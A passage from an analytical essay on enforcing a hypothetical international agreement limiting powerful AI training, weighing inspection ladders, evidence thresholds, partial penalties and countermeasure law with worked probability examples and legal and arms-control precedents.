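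A verifier faces the same trap when it needs strong evidence to enter a site and that evidence is inside. Kaplow discusses using smaller steps to ease the trade-off. In a lawsuit over a failed operation, for example, the judge might first allow access to that patient's records and interviews with the people in the operating room, but not to everything the hospital holds on surgery. A verifier could similarly ask for the records of jobs that ran during the three suspicious weeks before asking for any code.

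Of the kinds of legal decision Kaplow considers, the closest to the inspection example is the approval of future conduct, such as a merger or a new drug. In such decisions, more investigation has value only if it might change the decision. In the example, even a free inspection would be useless if confidence in a breach were below about 6%, because states still would not impose sanctions after a positive result. It would also be useless above 69%, because they would impose sanctions even after a negative result. With its cost of 2 included, the inspection is worthwhile only between 8% and 66%.

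The order of the steps also matters. Kaplow's rough rule is to start with the step that yields the most useful information for its cost. Suppose two equally informative checks cost 2 and 10, and either would end the investigation in 70% of cases. Starting with the cheaper check costs 5 on average, because the verifier needs the expensive one in only 30% of cases. Starting with the expensive check costs 10.6. This is a good reason to ask for an explanation or records before sending inspectors.

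Kaplow also questions the common assumption that later steps in a ladder should always require stronger evidence. Once a court has paid for a trial, that cost no longer counts against a finding of liability, so it could make sense to require less evidence to win a trial than to start one. The same is true in the inspection example, where sanctions without an inspection require 66% confidence, but after an inspection the threshold returns to one third if no further check is available.

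Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Multistage Adjudication*, concludes from a formal model that the best rule for early stages differs in kind from the rule for final liability. Negotiators therefore could not simply take the standard of evidence for sanctions and lower it by a fixed amount for each earlier step. Kaplow also finds that if a legal system puts its cheap and informative steps first, the standard should tend to be lower early on and higher later than it otherwise would be. This gives supporters of a ladder a reason to want several good checks before sanctions. Without those checks, they would have to justify a rising standard on other grounds, such as fairness to the accused or the danger of retaliation.

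Most of Kaplow's analysis concerns people who have not yet decided how to act. Continuing more cases deters harmful conduct, but it also discourages harmless conduct that might attract suspicion. Continuing more cases is therefore right only if the gain from deterrence exceeds the loss from discouraging harmless conduct plus the cost of the proceedings.

The inspection example leaves out deterrence, and including it probably strengthens the case for a ladder. Among the 100 suspicious cases, a violator's chance of facing sanctions rises from 62% under the best single threshold to 85% with inspections, while an innocent party's chance falls from 14% to 11%. A state that wanted to run a banned project without triggering a response would also have to keep suspicion below 8% instead of below 33%. But 65 of the 66 innocent parties would have to undergo an inspection, and some developers might avoid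 lawful work that looks suspicious. Kaplow warns that such effects are hard to measure even in established areas of law.

### Police stops and agency inspections

American criminal procedure has used graded standards for decades. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a Cleveland detective watched two men walk past the same shop window repeatedly. He suspected that they were planning a robbery, stopped them, patted them down and found pistols. The US Supreme Court upheld the search even though the detective had lacked the evidence for an arrest.

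Under that decision, police may briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion, which must rest on specific facts and not a hunch. Police need probable cause, a stronger standard, to make an arrest, and a court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The state needs better evidence as it takes away more of a person's liberty, though American courts do not attach percentages to the three standards.

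The stop in Cleveland also produced new evidence. The detective began with a suspicion about two men, and within minutes he had found the pistols. A ladder's supporters hope that questions and inspections will likewise give states facts that they could not have obtained by waiting.

In a 1970 case that Kaplow quotes, Justice John Marshall Harlan explained the highest standard of proof in terms that fit the earlier formula. He wrote that the standard should reflect how much harm each type of mistaken verdict does to society. Most people regard convicting an innocent person as far worse than acquitting a guilty one, so the threshold is high.

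The analogy to policing is weaker on authority. A police officer can stop a suspect without the suspect's permission, but under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites. An independent court decides whether to convict a suspect, while the draft allows a state that suspects a breach to judge the evidence itself and then attack. An agreement would need some equivalent of both the officer's power to stop suspects and the court's independence for the policing precedent to apply fully.

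Government agencies offer another comparison because they supervise companies over many years and often want compliance more than punishment. *The Rediscovered Stages of Agency Adjudication* (2022) argues that US administrative law was designed around informal early stages, such as investigations, inspections and conferences, that are enough to settle the vast majority of matters. Kaplow gives the example of US merger reviews. Companies may abandon a merger after the competition authorities ask for more information and then decide to challenge it, before a court has made even a preliminary ruling.

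These examples support the claim that early steps can settle disputes by themselves. But everyone involved knows that the agency can go to court next, so a company that abandons a merger may be responding to that prospect as much as to the agency's questions.

### Breaches that nobody intended

Besides helping to find out who is guilty, early steps may end a breach directly if the party did not intend it. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes developed this idea in *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the best-known work of the managerial school of treaty compliance. They argued that states usually mean to keep the treaties they sign, and that most violations have other causes, such as an ambiguous treaty, a lack of money or skill to carry it out, or a need for more time to adapt. Sanctions do little about these problems, so the Chayeses preferred openness, discussion and technical help.

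All three causes could arise under an AI agreement. Engineers might disagree about which operations count towards a limit on training runs, or whether a later round of training belongs to the same run. A government with few specialists might not know what every large data centre on its territory is doing. A company might need months to install the monitoring equipment that a new rule requires.

Nuclear arms control provides some evidence for the managerial view. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, report that many early compliance concerns came from vague or ambiguous treaty language. Each treaty set up a commission where the two governments could discuss such concerns in private. Most issues were fairly technical, and the parties could resolve them by explaining an activity or adjusting a procedure. Neither government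 had to accept an outside body's judgement, and Washington and Beijing would probably require the same condition in any agreement.

Baker and colleagues mention a permanent expert commission, an idea that comes from Allan Krass's 1985 study of verification. The commission's sole purpose would be to preserve the agreement and build confidence, so a party would find it easier to admit a mistake there than to a body deciding whether to punish it.

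In the earlier example of 27 data centres with a suspicious power pattern, suppose that five of the eight violators had misread the rules and would stop as soon as somebody asked. A round of questions would end five breaches with little effort or disruption. Even if none of the innocent operators could clear themselves, 3 deliberate violators would remain among 22 sites. Confidence that any one of those sites was in breach would be about 14%, which is still high enough to justify inspections. If states had used sanctions instead, they would have punished five parties that only needed an explanation of the rules.

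How well this experience applies to AI depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. Podvig and Woolf note that some of the US–Soviet treaties confirmed decisions that both sides would probably have made anyway, so violations would have had little military value. A ban on the most powerful AI systems would restrict its parties much more, and a larger share of the breaches might be deliberate. Podvig and Woolf also find that consultation works best when both sides want to avoid a political dispute. It helped resolve two of the three disputes they examine. In the third, over a Russian cruise missile that the United States said violated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the two governments never agreed on a solution.

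## The case that a ladder only postpones the choice

Critics can accept this arithmetic and still object that a ladder only postpones the choice states hoped to avoid, which is whether to punish a party that may be innocent. They also worry that the delay gives a violator time to hide and a reluctant government time to lose interest. Most of their arguments come from Cold War arms control.

### The last step still needs a threshold

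Suppose we are 20% confident that a site is in breach, and an inspection lowers the expected loss from 20 to 10. The inspection itself accounts for only 2 of the remaining 10. Breaches that the inspectors miss account for 4, and innocent parties that they wrongly flag account for the other 4.

In 1,000 such cases, 200 parties would be in breach. Inspectors would flag 160 of them, along with 80 of the 800 innocent parties, so states that sanctioned everyone on the list would be wrong a third of the time. With only two responses, the best choice at a 20% chance of breach was to do nothing. With the ladder, states would therefore catch 160 violators but also make 80 false accusations that they would not otherwise have made.

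More checks would shrink these numbers, but someone would still have to decide how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should live with, and that neither came from seismology. The two sides also disagreed on other matters, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive checks.

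The best reply is that the ladder has halved the expected loss and made the remaining choice easier. The two governments described earlier had thresholds for sanctions of 11% and 60%, so they disagree at 20% confidence. An inspection moves confidence to either 67% or 5%, and they agree at both levels. A third government that insisted on 90% would still refuse to act at 67%, so an agreement that includes such a government has only postponed its argument, although fewer cases will end in one.

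### Many small acts

A violator might also avoid the upper steps by never doing anything that looks bad enough to trigger them. The usual name for this is salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the term to at least the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to slice away ever-larger parts of their own party.

The economist Thomas Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War in *The Art of Commitment*, comparing it to a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with both feet in the water, then stands up, then wades without going deeper, then goes a little deeper. No single movement seems worth a fight, and soon the parents are calling to the child not to swim out of sight. States test each other's commitments in much the same way. They try something minor, call it an accident if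 they meet resistance, and treat it as a precedent if they don't.

Under an AI agreement, the slices might be a late declaration, a week of odd power readings or a team of inspectors kept waiting at the gate. Each has a plausible innocent explanation. If each leads only to a letter asking for an explanation, the violator learns that ambiguous acts have no serious consequences.

A verifier can respond by combining the evidence from separate incidents. It starts with the odds that a site is in breach and multiplies them, for each incident, by how much more likely that incident is at a guilty site than at an innocent one. Wald's method does the same for each inspection. Suppose 5% of sites are in breach, which is odds of 1 to 19, and each incident is three times as likely at a guilty site. One incident raises the odds to 3 to 19, or 14%. The verifier has to keep a running total, because if it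 opens a new file for each incident, its estimate will never rise above 14%.

| Incidents at the site | Confidence if each is judged alone | Confidence from a running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 14% | 32% |
| 3 | 14% | 59% |
| 4 | 14% | 81% |

In the earlier example, states needed 66% confidence to impose sanctions without an inspection. Their combined confidence passes that level with the fourth incident, although no single incident comes near it on its own.

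The verifier also has to count quiet periods, or it will conclude that any site that stays open long enough is guilty. Suppose that in any three months a guilty site has a 30% chance of an incident and an innocent one has a 10% chance. A quiet quarter is slightly more likely at an innocent site (90% against 70%), so it lowers the odds of guilt by about a fifth. Four incidents in a year and a half would leave confidence in guilt at 72%, but the same number over ten years, about what an honest operator should expect, would leave it below 0.1%.

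As with repeated inspections, this works only if the incidents are independent once we know whether the site is guilty, and often they will not be. If one faulty meter produces four strange readings, the last three add almost nothing, and confidence should stay near 14%. Four intelligence reports that rest on the same informant are worth little more than one. Suspicion can also reinforce itself, because a verifier that watches a site more closely will find more small irregularities, even if the site is innocent. Verifiers can correct for these problems by counting incidents that might share a cause as one, and by comparing closely watched sites only with each other. This takes judgement, and in the early years of an agreement nobody would know how often honest operators make mistakes.

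When the small acts are undisputed but too minor to punish, the parties have to add up the acts themselves rather than the suspicion. Daley asks, for instance, how a limit on computation should count a training run spread across several firms or countries. The parties would need to agree on an answer before the first dispute.

Schelling also doubts that salami tactics always work. The Soviet Union tested American patience in Cuba for a long time and eventually exceeded it. Schelling suggests that a country with a reputation for sometimes reacting when it does not have to will be tested less often. Early steps that take little effort could help to build that reputation. Governments overlook minor offences partly because responding is a nuisance, but asking a question is so easy that they could challenge every offence. At least occasionally, though, the questions would have to lead to stronger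 action.

### Questions warn the suspect

An innocent party that receives a question will look for its records. A guilty one may do the same, but it also learns that it is under suspicion and can use the time before inspectors arrive to remove evidence or move its work. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a suspect could have six days or more.

Suppose a warning reduced the inspectors' detection rate from 80% to 50%. At 20% confidence, the expected loss from inspecting would rise from 10 to 16, which is still less than the loss of 20 from doing nothing. Inspecting would stop being worthwhile only if the detection rate fell below 30%. A clean result would also be less reassuring, since it would leave confidence at 12% instead of 5%.

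States can question a suspected party and watch its site at the same time. An intelligence agency can start observing the site before diplomats send their question, then see whether anything changes when it arrives. If the site suddenly empties, that would add to the suspicion. Scher and colleagues partly allow for this. Their draft forbids parties to interfere with each other's satellites and other national means of verification, or to deliberately conceal activity from them. A cover-up would therefore also be a breach, and perhaps easier to prove than the suspected one. The draft also lets officials watch the site during the 24 hours before access and inspect anyone who leaves.

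That last protection starts only when the Council orders an inspection, so the site's exits go unwatched for at least five days after the question. The draft would be stronger if the right to watch the exits began with the question. The suspect would have to accept this in advance, and it would be a heavier burden than a letter.

Sometimes a warning alone ends a breach, because the violator stops a banned run when questioned, even if nobody ever proves the breach happened. This works well when the danger comes from the run itself, but not if the violator can start again somewhere else.

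### Something to do in place of acting

Better inspections and record-keeping help only governments that want to act on what they learn. Fred Iklé, who later ran the US government's arms control agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator that expects to gain more from cheating than it would lose from the consequences. He made the point for a wider audience the following year in an article called "After Detection—What?"

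*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes Iklé's article at length. Iklé warned that a violator might hope to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction to its cheating. He expected the world to forget quickly, and the injured country to hesitate for fear of damaging policies it valued more. He also distinguished measures that only restore the earlier military balance from those that also punish. If restoration is the worst that can happen, the cheater's view is, in Iklé's words, "heads you lose, tails we're even," and the violator has nothing to lose by cheating.

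The early steps on a ladder are milder than restoration. Suppose cheating is worth 100 to a violator who gets away with it, and states detect 80% of breaches. If they take back the gains of every violator they detect, any additional penalty above 25 makes cheating unprofitable on average. If they do this to only half of them and let the rest keep their gains, the penalty has to exceed 150. Governments that are less willing to punish therefore have to threaten a much larger penalty, which they are even less likely to carry out.

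Critics fear that a ladder gives governments a respectable excuse for their reluctance to punish. Roberts observes that other governments must sometimes find it more convenient to argue with Washington about evidence than to join in punishment. Under a ladder, such a government can always ask for one more inspection, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was following Wald's method or protecting a trade deal.

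Scholars known as the enforcement school developed the theory behind this worry in reply to the Chayeses and their managerial school. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly keep their treaties without much punishment, but deny that this proves punishment unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras play no more wrong notes at concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals. Rehearsals may be useless, or the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states may keep their treaties because they mostly sign ones that require little of them.

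Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In their model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. If one cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a while. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a punishment of only two periods to make cheating unprofitable. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Even permanent abandonment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

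By this measure, a ban on the most powerful AI systems would be very deep. If Downs and colleagues are right, questions and technical help would not be enough to maintain compliance with it.

This argument allows for asking questions first. The tariff example assumes we know whether a country has cheated, but an AI verifier would often be unsure. Punishing innocent parties weakens deterrence, because staying honest no longer protects a country from punishment. Downs and colleagues require only that the violator's loss from the eventual punishment be at least as large as its potential gain from the violation. A ladder with a severe enough top step could meet that requirement.

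Governments also avoid acting when there is no ladder. *Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, a study of declassified American documents, found that US leaders deliberately obscured some nuclear violations when they believed that a country's progress was irreversible and that publicity would lead other countries to break the rules too. A nervous government has a strong reason to do nothing if its only other option is severe punishment.

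Negotiators can at least make stalling visible by limiting how many times anyone may repeat an inspection, giving the Council a deadline, and having each case move to the next step unless members vote to stop it. In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) advise the United States to identify likely violations in advance and decide, as far as possible, how it would respond. They admit that a government may not want to be seen preparing for a partner to cheat. Procedural rules would expose a government that was stalling but would not make it willing to act, so better design does less to answer this argument than the critics' others.

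### Automatic consequences

Critics who agree about these weaknesses can draw opposite conclusions. One is that a single bright line with an automatic penalty should replace the ladder. Schelling compares this to a trip-wire, which explodes when an enemy crosses it, so nobody can lose their nerve and hold back. The threatened harm can be far out of proportion to what the wire protects, because the explosion never happens if the threat works. Downs and colleagues mention the extreme version for treaties, the "grim strategy", in which any violation ends cooperation permanently.

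An automatic penalty would deal well with reluctant governments and with small acts that clearly cross the line, but it could not forgive mistakes. In the earlier example, the five operators who misread the rules would receive the same punishment as the three who meant to cheat. False alarms would be worse still. If a false alarm has a 5% chance each year of setting off a grim strategy, an agreement that everybody obeys has a 40% chance of collapsing within ten years.

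The line also has to be something a verifier can measure, such as the number of operations in a training run. Daley notes that better algorithms can let a compliant run produce the capability the limit was meant to prevent. An automatic rule would then penalize a harmless run above the limit and miss a dangerous one below it.

The rule also needs a threshold, because the parties still have to decide how much evidence triggers the penalty. Demanding a verification system that gives clear answers, as American officials did in the later Cold War, may not solve this. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* explains that a better system deters more cheating, so its alarms can still be ambiguous because the suspect was less likely to have cheated in the first place.

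Some invented numbers show the effect. A weak system detects 40% of breaches and wrongly flags 10% of innocent parties. Out of 1,000 parties, 300 cheat because they expect to escape detection. The system flags 120 violators and 70 innocent parties, so an alarm means a breach 63% of the time. A good system detects 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of innocent parties, and it deters enough parties that only 40 cheat. It flags 36 violators and 48 innocent parties, so an alarm means a breach only 43% of the time. The good system results in fewer breaches and fewer false alarms, but its alarms are more ambiguous. A rule that imposed penalties at 50% confidence would penalize parties flagged by the weak system but not those flagged by the good one. Once violators noticed, the cheating would return.

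### Acting early

The opposite conclusion is that states should take severe action on weaker evidence when the harm would be irreversible. Scher and colleagues justify their Protective Actions, which include sabotage and military strikes, by the scale and speed of the threat from superintelligence. They argue that states must intervene before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would also have to control every use of it. Daley, who discusses a much milder agreement, makes a similar point about timing. A verifier that detects a banned run after the developer has trained and copied the model has "information, not a warning". His remedy is a faster ladder, with monitoring during training, rapid challenges and gradually increasing consequences.

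Acting early removes most of the protection that evidence gives the innocent. With a loss of 100,000 for a missed breach and 900 for a mistaken strike, the simple formula put the threshold for a strike at about 0.9%. In the example of 200 data centres, 173 showed no suspicious power pattern, and 2 of those were violators. Confidence in a breach at each of the 173 is therefore about 1.2%, which is above the threshold. Taken literally, the formula would favour striking every site in the example, including those with normal readings. Scher and colleagues, who require credible evidence, do not propose anything like this. But the calculation shows that evidence has little effect on the decision once the feared harm is large enough.

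The same numbers support inspecting first. At one of the sites with normal readings, the expected loss is 1,156 from doing nothing, 890 from striking immediately, and 322 from inspecting and then striking only if the result is positive. So even a government that fears a missed breach this much should want to inspect before it strikes, provided that the inspection can finish before the harm is done. Scher and colleagues seem to agree, since they set deadlines in hours and days in the hope that parties will wait for a ruling before using force.

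## Scaling the penalty to the strength of the evidence

States could also punish lightly on moderate evidence and more heavily on strong evidence. If they were 60% sure of a breach, for instance, they might cut a country's supply of new AI chips by a quarter, and stop deliveries altogether once they were 95% sure.

Most of the early steps discussed so far are meant to gather information. An inspection burdens the host, but only as a side effect of helping the verifier learn more. A partial penalty is meant to burden the host, and it does not change the verifier's confidence that a breach occurred.

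In the example used throughout, at 30% confidence, the expected loss is 30 for doing nothing and 35 for full sanctions. If half a sanction does half the harm to an innocent party and removes half the harm of a breach, its expected loss is 32.5, which is still worse than doing nothing. A partial penalty does better only if its effects are disproportionate to its size. If half a sanction did a quarter of the harm to an innocent party and removed three quarters of the harm of a breach, its expected loss would be 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 12.5, or about 16. That is plausible for late declarations, where a modest fine may be enough to change a company's habits, but much less so for a training run that could end in a dangerous system, because a penalty that fails to stop the run leaves nearly all the harm in place.

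This calculation leaves out deterrence, which is where legal scholars have found the best arguments for graded penalties.

### Graded punishment in criminal law

Courts once openly punished people on partial proof. Fisher (2012), in *Conviction Without Conviction*, notes that Roman-canon law, and later medieval English and continental law, required two witnesses for "full proof" of a serious crime. One witness amounted to "half proof", which justified a lenient punishment. Modern criminal courts acquit anyone whose guilt is not proved to the required standard. When they convict, they are supposed to ignore any remaining doubt in choosing the sentence.

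In *The Size of the Sanction*, Lando (2004) uses a mathematical model to argue that sentences should depend on the strength of the evidence. In the model, people commit a crime if they gain more from it than they expect to lose through punishment, and strong evidence is more typical of guilty defendants than of innocent ones. Lando starts with the same sentence for everyone convicted, then divides the convictions into two groups, one with weaker evidence and one with stronger, so that an offender is equally likely to land in either. The court takes a little off the sentence in the weaker group and adds the same amount in the stronger one. An offender's expected punishment stays the same, and so does deterrence. But more of the innocent defendants are in the weaker group, so innocent people serve less time in total and society spends less on punishment.

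Lando illustrates this with two trials, one in which guilt is 99% certain and one in which it is 90% certain. If both sentences are three years, innocent people can be expected to serve a total of 0.33 years. If the sentence is five years in the more certain case and one year in the other, that total falls to 0.15 years, and deterrence rises by about 3%.

The result requires punishment to be costly for society, which is true of prison and of most trade sanctions. It also requires potential offenders to understand that courts sometimes punish the innocent. A third condition, that the risk of wrongful conviction does not make the offence more attractive, is harder to meet under an AI agreement. Murder meets it, because when someone decides against a murder there is no body and so no trial. Lando notes that speeding is different, because the police can accuse a driver who kept to the limit.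 A data centre that complies with the agreement but has odd power readings could be wrongly accused in the same way.

Lando would still require a minimum level of evidence for any punishment. Fisher would punish on weaker evidence, with a life sentence for guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a shorter sentence for "clear and convincing" evidence, and perhaps a fine if guilt is only more likely than not. Fisher points out that Lando's reasoning, taken alone, could support the opposite policy, because if punishment deters best when guilt is most certain, courts should reserve it for the most certain cases.

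Fisher's case for lower thresholds therefore needs more support. One reason to lower them is that each extra year in prison may matter less to offenders than the last, so a likely short sentence deters them more than an unlikely long one. Another is that strong evidence may be so hard to get that a high threshold lets many guilty people go free.

Strong evidence will probably be scarce in AI verification too. It is harder to judge whether states care less about each additional sanction. The first public penalty may do most of the damage to a government's reputation, but an economy can withstand a few restrictions and still be badly damaged by many.

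Lower thresholds would punish more innocent people. Fisher fairly replies that a short wrongful sentence is a much smaller injustice than a long one, but this does not answer the worry that a state able to punish on partial proof has more power over everyone. In *The Economic Case for Probability-Based Sentencing*, Siegel and Strulovici (2019) propose a change that avoids this problem. They start with a court that can only acquit or convict and already uses the best single sentence, then shorten the sentence for those convicted on weaker evidence. Society is better off because the single sentence was a compromise across everyone convicted, and so was too harsh for the group with more innocent people. Nobody faces a longer sentence or a higher chance of conviction.

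This requires juries to keep convicting the same people as before. It also assumes that an innocent person treats the risk of prosecution as negligible, which raises the speeding problem again. It supports only a discount for doubtful convictions, so a new penalty for parties who would otherwise have gone free needs a separate argument.

### A lower penalty for admitting a breach

There is little reason to grade punishment by the strength of the evidence if the suspect can confess. In *Judicial Mechanism Design* (Siegel and Strulovici, 2021), a defendant who knows whether they are guilty can admit or deny the charge before the evidence comes in. A defendant who admits guilt receives a sentence that need not depend on the evidence. One who denies it receives no punishment if the evidence falls below a threshold and the maximum otherwise. Denial is unattractive to guilty defendants because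 they know the evidence will probably be strong. Without the option to confess, the best system for handling people already arrested would impose some punishment even after an acquittal.

In the earlier example, a violator that denies a breach has an 80% chance of a positive inspection result. If the maximum sanction is 100, the violator should accept any penalty below 80 in return for admitting the breach. An innocent party has a 10% chance of a positive result, so it would rather face the inspection than accept a penalty above 10.

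If the scheme works and every violator confesses, everyone who denies a breach is innocent. The enforcing states must still sanction any of them whom the inspectors flag, or violators will stop confessing. Siegel and Strulovici assume that the designer of the system can commit to this, and that harsher sentences do not change the evidence. Rival governments would struggle to make that commitment, and a state facing the maximum sanction might hide its work more carefully. Even so, a reduced penalty for a prompt admission would be easy to write into a treaty, and it would not punish anyone on suspicion.

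### Scotland's third verdict

Until this year, Scottish juries could choose between guilty, not guilty and "not proven". A "not proven" verdict was an acquittal and carried no punishment, but it could leave people thinking the accused was probably guilty. Siegel and Strulovici's 2019 paper shows how such a verdict could be useful, either by sparing the clearly innocent some of the suspicion that falls on everyone acquitted or by casting suspicion on people who are probably guilty. Whether society gains depends on how much the stigma harms the innocent, how much good it does when it falls on the guilty, and how well the evidence separates the two groups.

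The public also has to know what the verdict means. The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research*, a study of 64 mock juries, found that jurors rarely discussed "not proven" at any length. When they did, they disagreed about its meaning and were unsure how it differed from "not guilty".

The Scottish Parliament voted 71 to 46 in September 2025 to abolish the not proven verdict (King, *From three verdicts to two*), and the change took effect for new trials on 1 January 2026. The justice secretary, Angela Constance, said that the verdict had no statutory definition, was widely misunderstood, and could deny closure to alleged victims and leave the accused with a lingering stigma (Scottish Government, *Abolition of not proven verdict*). The Scottish Government's 2021 public consultation, *The not proven verdict and related reforms*, drew 200 responses, and 62% of respondents favoured a two-verdict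 system.

Parliament also raised the majority needed for a conviction from 8 of the 15 jurors to 10. The mock juries help to explain why, since jurors were most likely to favour a guilty verdict under the system that abolition alone would have created. The WS Society's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* (2026) noted in June that nobody had yet fully assessed the reform's effects.

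Scotland's "not proven" verdict carried no penalty, so it doesn't show whether small punishments on moderate evidence deter anyone. It is more useful as a warning about vague labels. If a verifier could publish a finding of "unresolved", it might stay on a government's record for years, while other governments interpreted it as anything from a clerical problem to near-certain guilt. Negotiators who want such a finding should define it and set a date on which it lapses unless new evidence appears.

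### Strings of ambiguous incidents

Partial penalties could also deter the strings of unclear violations that worry Baker and colleagues. Suppose each violation is worth 5 to the violator, the full penalty is 20, and the evidence supports only 40% confidence in each case. If states impose penalties only above 66% confidence, the violator gains 5 every time. If they scale the penalty to their confidence, each violation brings a penalty of 8, which outweighs the gain. States could achieve the same average penalty by drawing lots and imposing the full 20 in 40% of cases, but governments seem unlikely to accept sanctions by lottery.

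The running total described earlier can handle some of these cases without punishing anyone on weak evidence, provided all the incidents bear on one question, such as whether a site is cheating. It is less useful when they concern separate questions, such as whether each of four companies in the same country ran a banned job.

Fisher describes a proposal for criminal courts, by Alon Harel and Ariel Porat, that addresses this problem. A court that requires 95% certainty and is 90% sure of each of two unrelated charges would normally acquit the defendant of both. But it is 99% sure that the defendant committed at least one of the crimes, so Harel and Porat would have it convict on one. By the same arithmetic, if there were four incidents, each at 60% confidence, the chance that at least one was a breach would be 97%. Like the running total, this works only if the incidents are independent.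 A country with many data centres would also accumulate doubtful incidents faster than a country with few.

A more promising approach is to define lesser breaches that are easier to prove. Teichman (2018) observes that criminal law already contains specially designed offences that in effect require weaker proof and carry lighter punishments. An AI agreement could impose a small penalty on an operator that fails to keep records of its jobs or to explain a power reading on time. The verifier could prove such a breach conclusively. An honest operator could avoid the penalty by keeping records and responding on time, but it could not reliably avoid a penalty for looking suspicious.

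### What an innocent party pays

The usual objection to partial penalties is that an innocent party under suspicion is penalized repeatedly and loses its reason to comply. In a hypothetical case, a violator has a 40% chance each year of producing strong evidence against itself and a 40% chance of producing only moderate evidence, while a compliant party's chances are 1% and 20%. The table compares three sets of penalties.

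| Penalties | Violator's expected loss | Compliant party's expected loss | Saving from compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on strong evidence | 40 | 1 | 39 |
| 100 on strong evidence, 30 on moderate | 52 | 7 | 45 |
| 115 on strong evidence | 46 | 1.2 | 45 |

The partial penalty strengthens the incentive to comply, so the simplest form of the objection fails. But a compliant party now loses seven times as much to penalties, and one that gains only 5 a year from the agreement would do better to leave. Raising the severe penalty to 115 instead would deter breaches about as well and do much less harm to compliant parties. With these numbers, partial penalties make sense only if states cannot or will not raise the severe penalty.

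In some conditions the objection is also right that a partial penalty does not improve compliance. If a law-abiding country with a large AI industry produces moderate evidence as often as a country that cheats, the partial penalty raises the expected penalty equally for complying and cheating, so it deters nothing. A penalty that lasts as long as the suspicion is worse, because it weakens the threat of the full penalty. If the full penalty is 100, a party already under a penalty of 30 has only 70 more to lose, so a 40% chance of strong evidence threatens it with an expected loss of 28 instead of 40.

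*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, September 2026) examines how institutions that can audit applicants' claims, such as lenders, should divide deterrence between detection and punishment. An applicant who considers faking a claim cares only about the chance of getting caught multiplied by what they would lose, so a 40% chance of losing 50 deters as much as a 20% chance of losing 100. Audits also wrongly flag some honest applicants. Under the paper's assumptions, the institution should audit just enough to deter cheating, because further audits only harm honest applicants, who eventually stop applying.

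Harsh penalties with few audits can deter as well as mild penalties with many, but they can do more harm to honest people who are wrongly accused. In a worked example by Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, the harm to a wrongly accused applicant grows with the square of the penalty. Doubling the penalty lets the institution halve its audits, which halves the number of false accusations, but each one does four times the harm, so the total harm doubles. An institution that bears none of this harm will choose the highest penalty allowed and audit as little as possible. A planner who takes the harm into account will audit more and punish less, and will add audits when the temptation to cheat is stronger. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that harsher penalties cannot replace detection without causing further harm when nobody can compensate the falsely accused.

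A government that sanctions a rival is more like the institution than the planner, since most of the harm from a mistake falls on someone else. The model assumes a single encounter with a known chance of an audit, whereas states deal with each other for decades and keep much of their intelligence secret. The warning still applies to the penalty of 115 in the table, which does little harm to honest parties only because strong evidence rarely points to them.

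Compensation would reduce the harm of penalizing an innocent party. States could collect partial fines as deposits and return them with interest if an investigation clears the suspect, who would then lose only the use of the money for a while. Delays caused by losing access to chips would be harder to compensate for.

### What a state may lawfully do on suspicion

International law distinguishes two kinds of hostile response, retorsion and countermeasures. Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation, such as ending voluntary aid or cancelling a research exchange, so a state may do it even if no one has committed a breach. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation to another state, such as suspending a promised tariff cut, and it is lawful only as a response to that state's own breach.

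The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out rules on countermeasures in articles 49 to 53 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Courts and governments often rely on the articles as a statement of customary law, although the articles are not a treaty. Under article 49, an injured state may take countermeasures only against a state that has actually broken an obligation, and only to bring it back into compliance. As far as possible, the injured state must choose measures that allow it to resume its own obligations later. Under articles 50 and 51, it may not use force or violate fundamental human rights, and its response must be proportionate to the injury. Article 52 requires it to ask the other state to comply, and to give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent measures to preserve its rights. Under article 53, it must end its countermeasures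 once the other state complies.

According to the Commission's commentary, a state that takes countermeasures based on its own judgement of a breach does so at its own risk. If the suspect turns out to be innocent, the state that took the countermeasure may itself be liable for breaking the law, even if its mistake was honest. A state that acts at 60% confidence has a 40% chance of punishing a state that did nothing wrong. A smaller countermeasure does not change those odds, so partial confidence in a breach does not justify one.

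| Step | Lawful on suspicion alone? |
|---|---|
| Asking questions or voicing concern in public | Yes |
| Expelling diplomats, ending voluntary aid or cancelling a research exchange | Yes, if no treaty forbids it |
| Refusing to sell chips | Yes, unless a trade agreement or other treaty requires the sale |
| Inspecting a site in another country | Only with the host state's consent, which it can give in advance by treaty |
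| Suspending an obligation owed to the suspect | No, unless the treaty allows it |
| Military strikes | No, and even a proven breach of an AI agreement would not be enough by itself |

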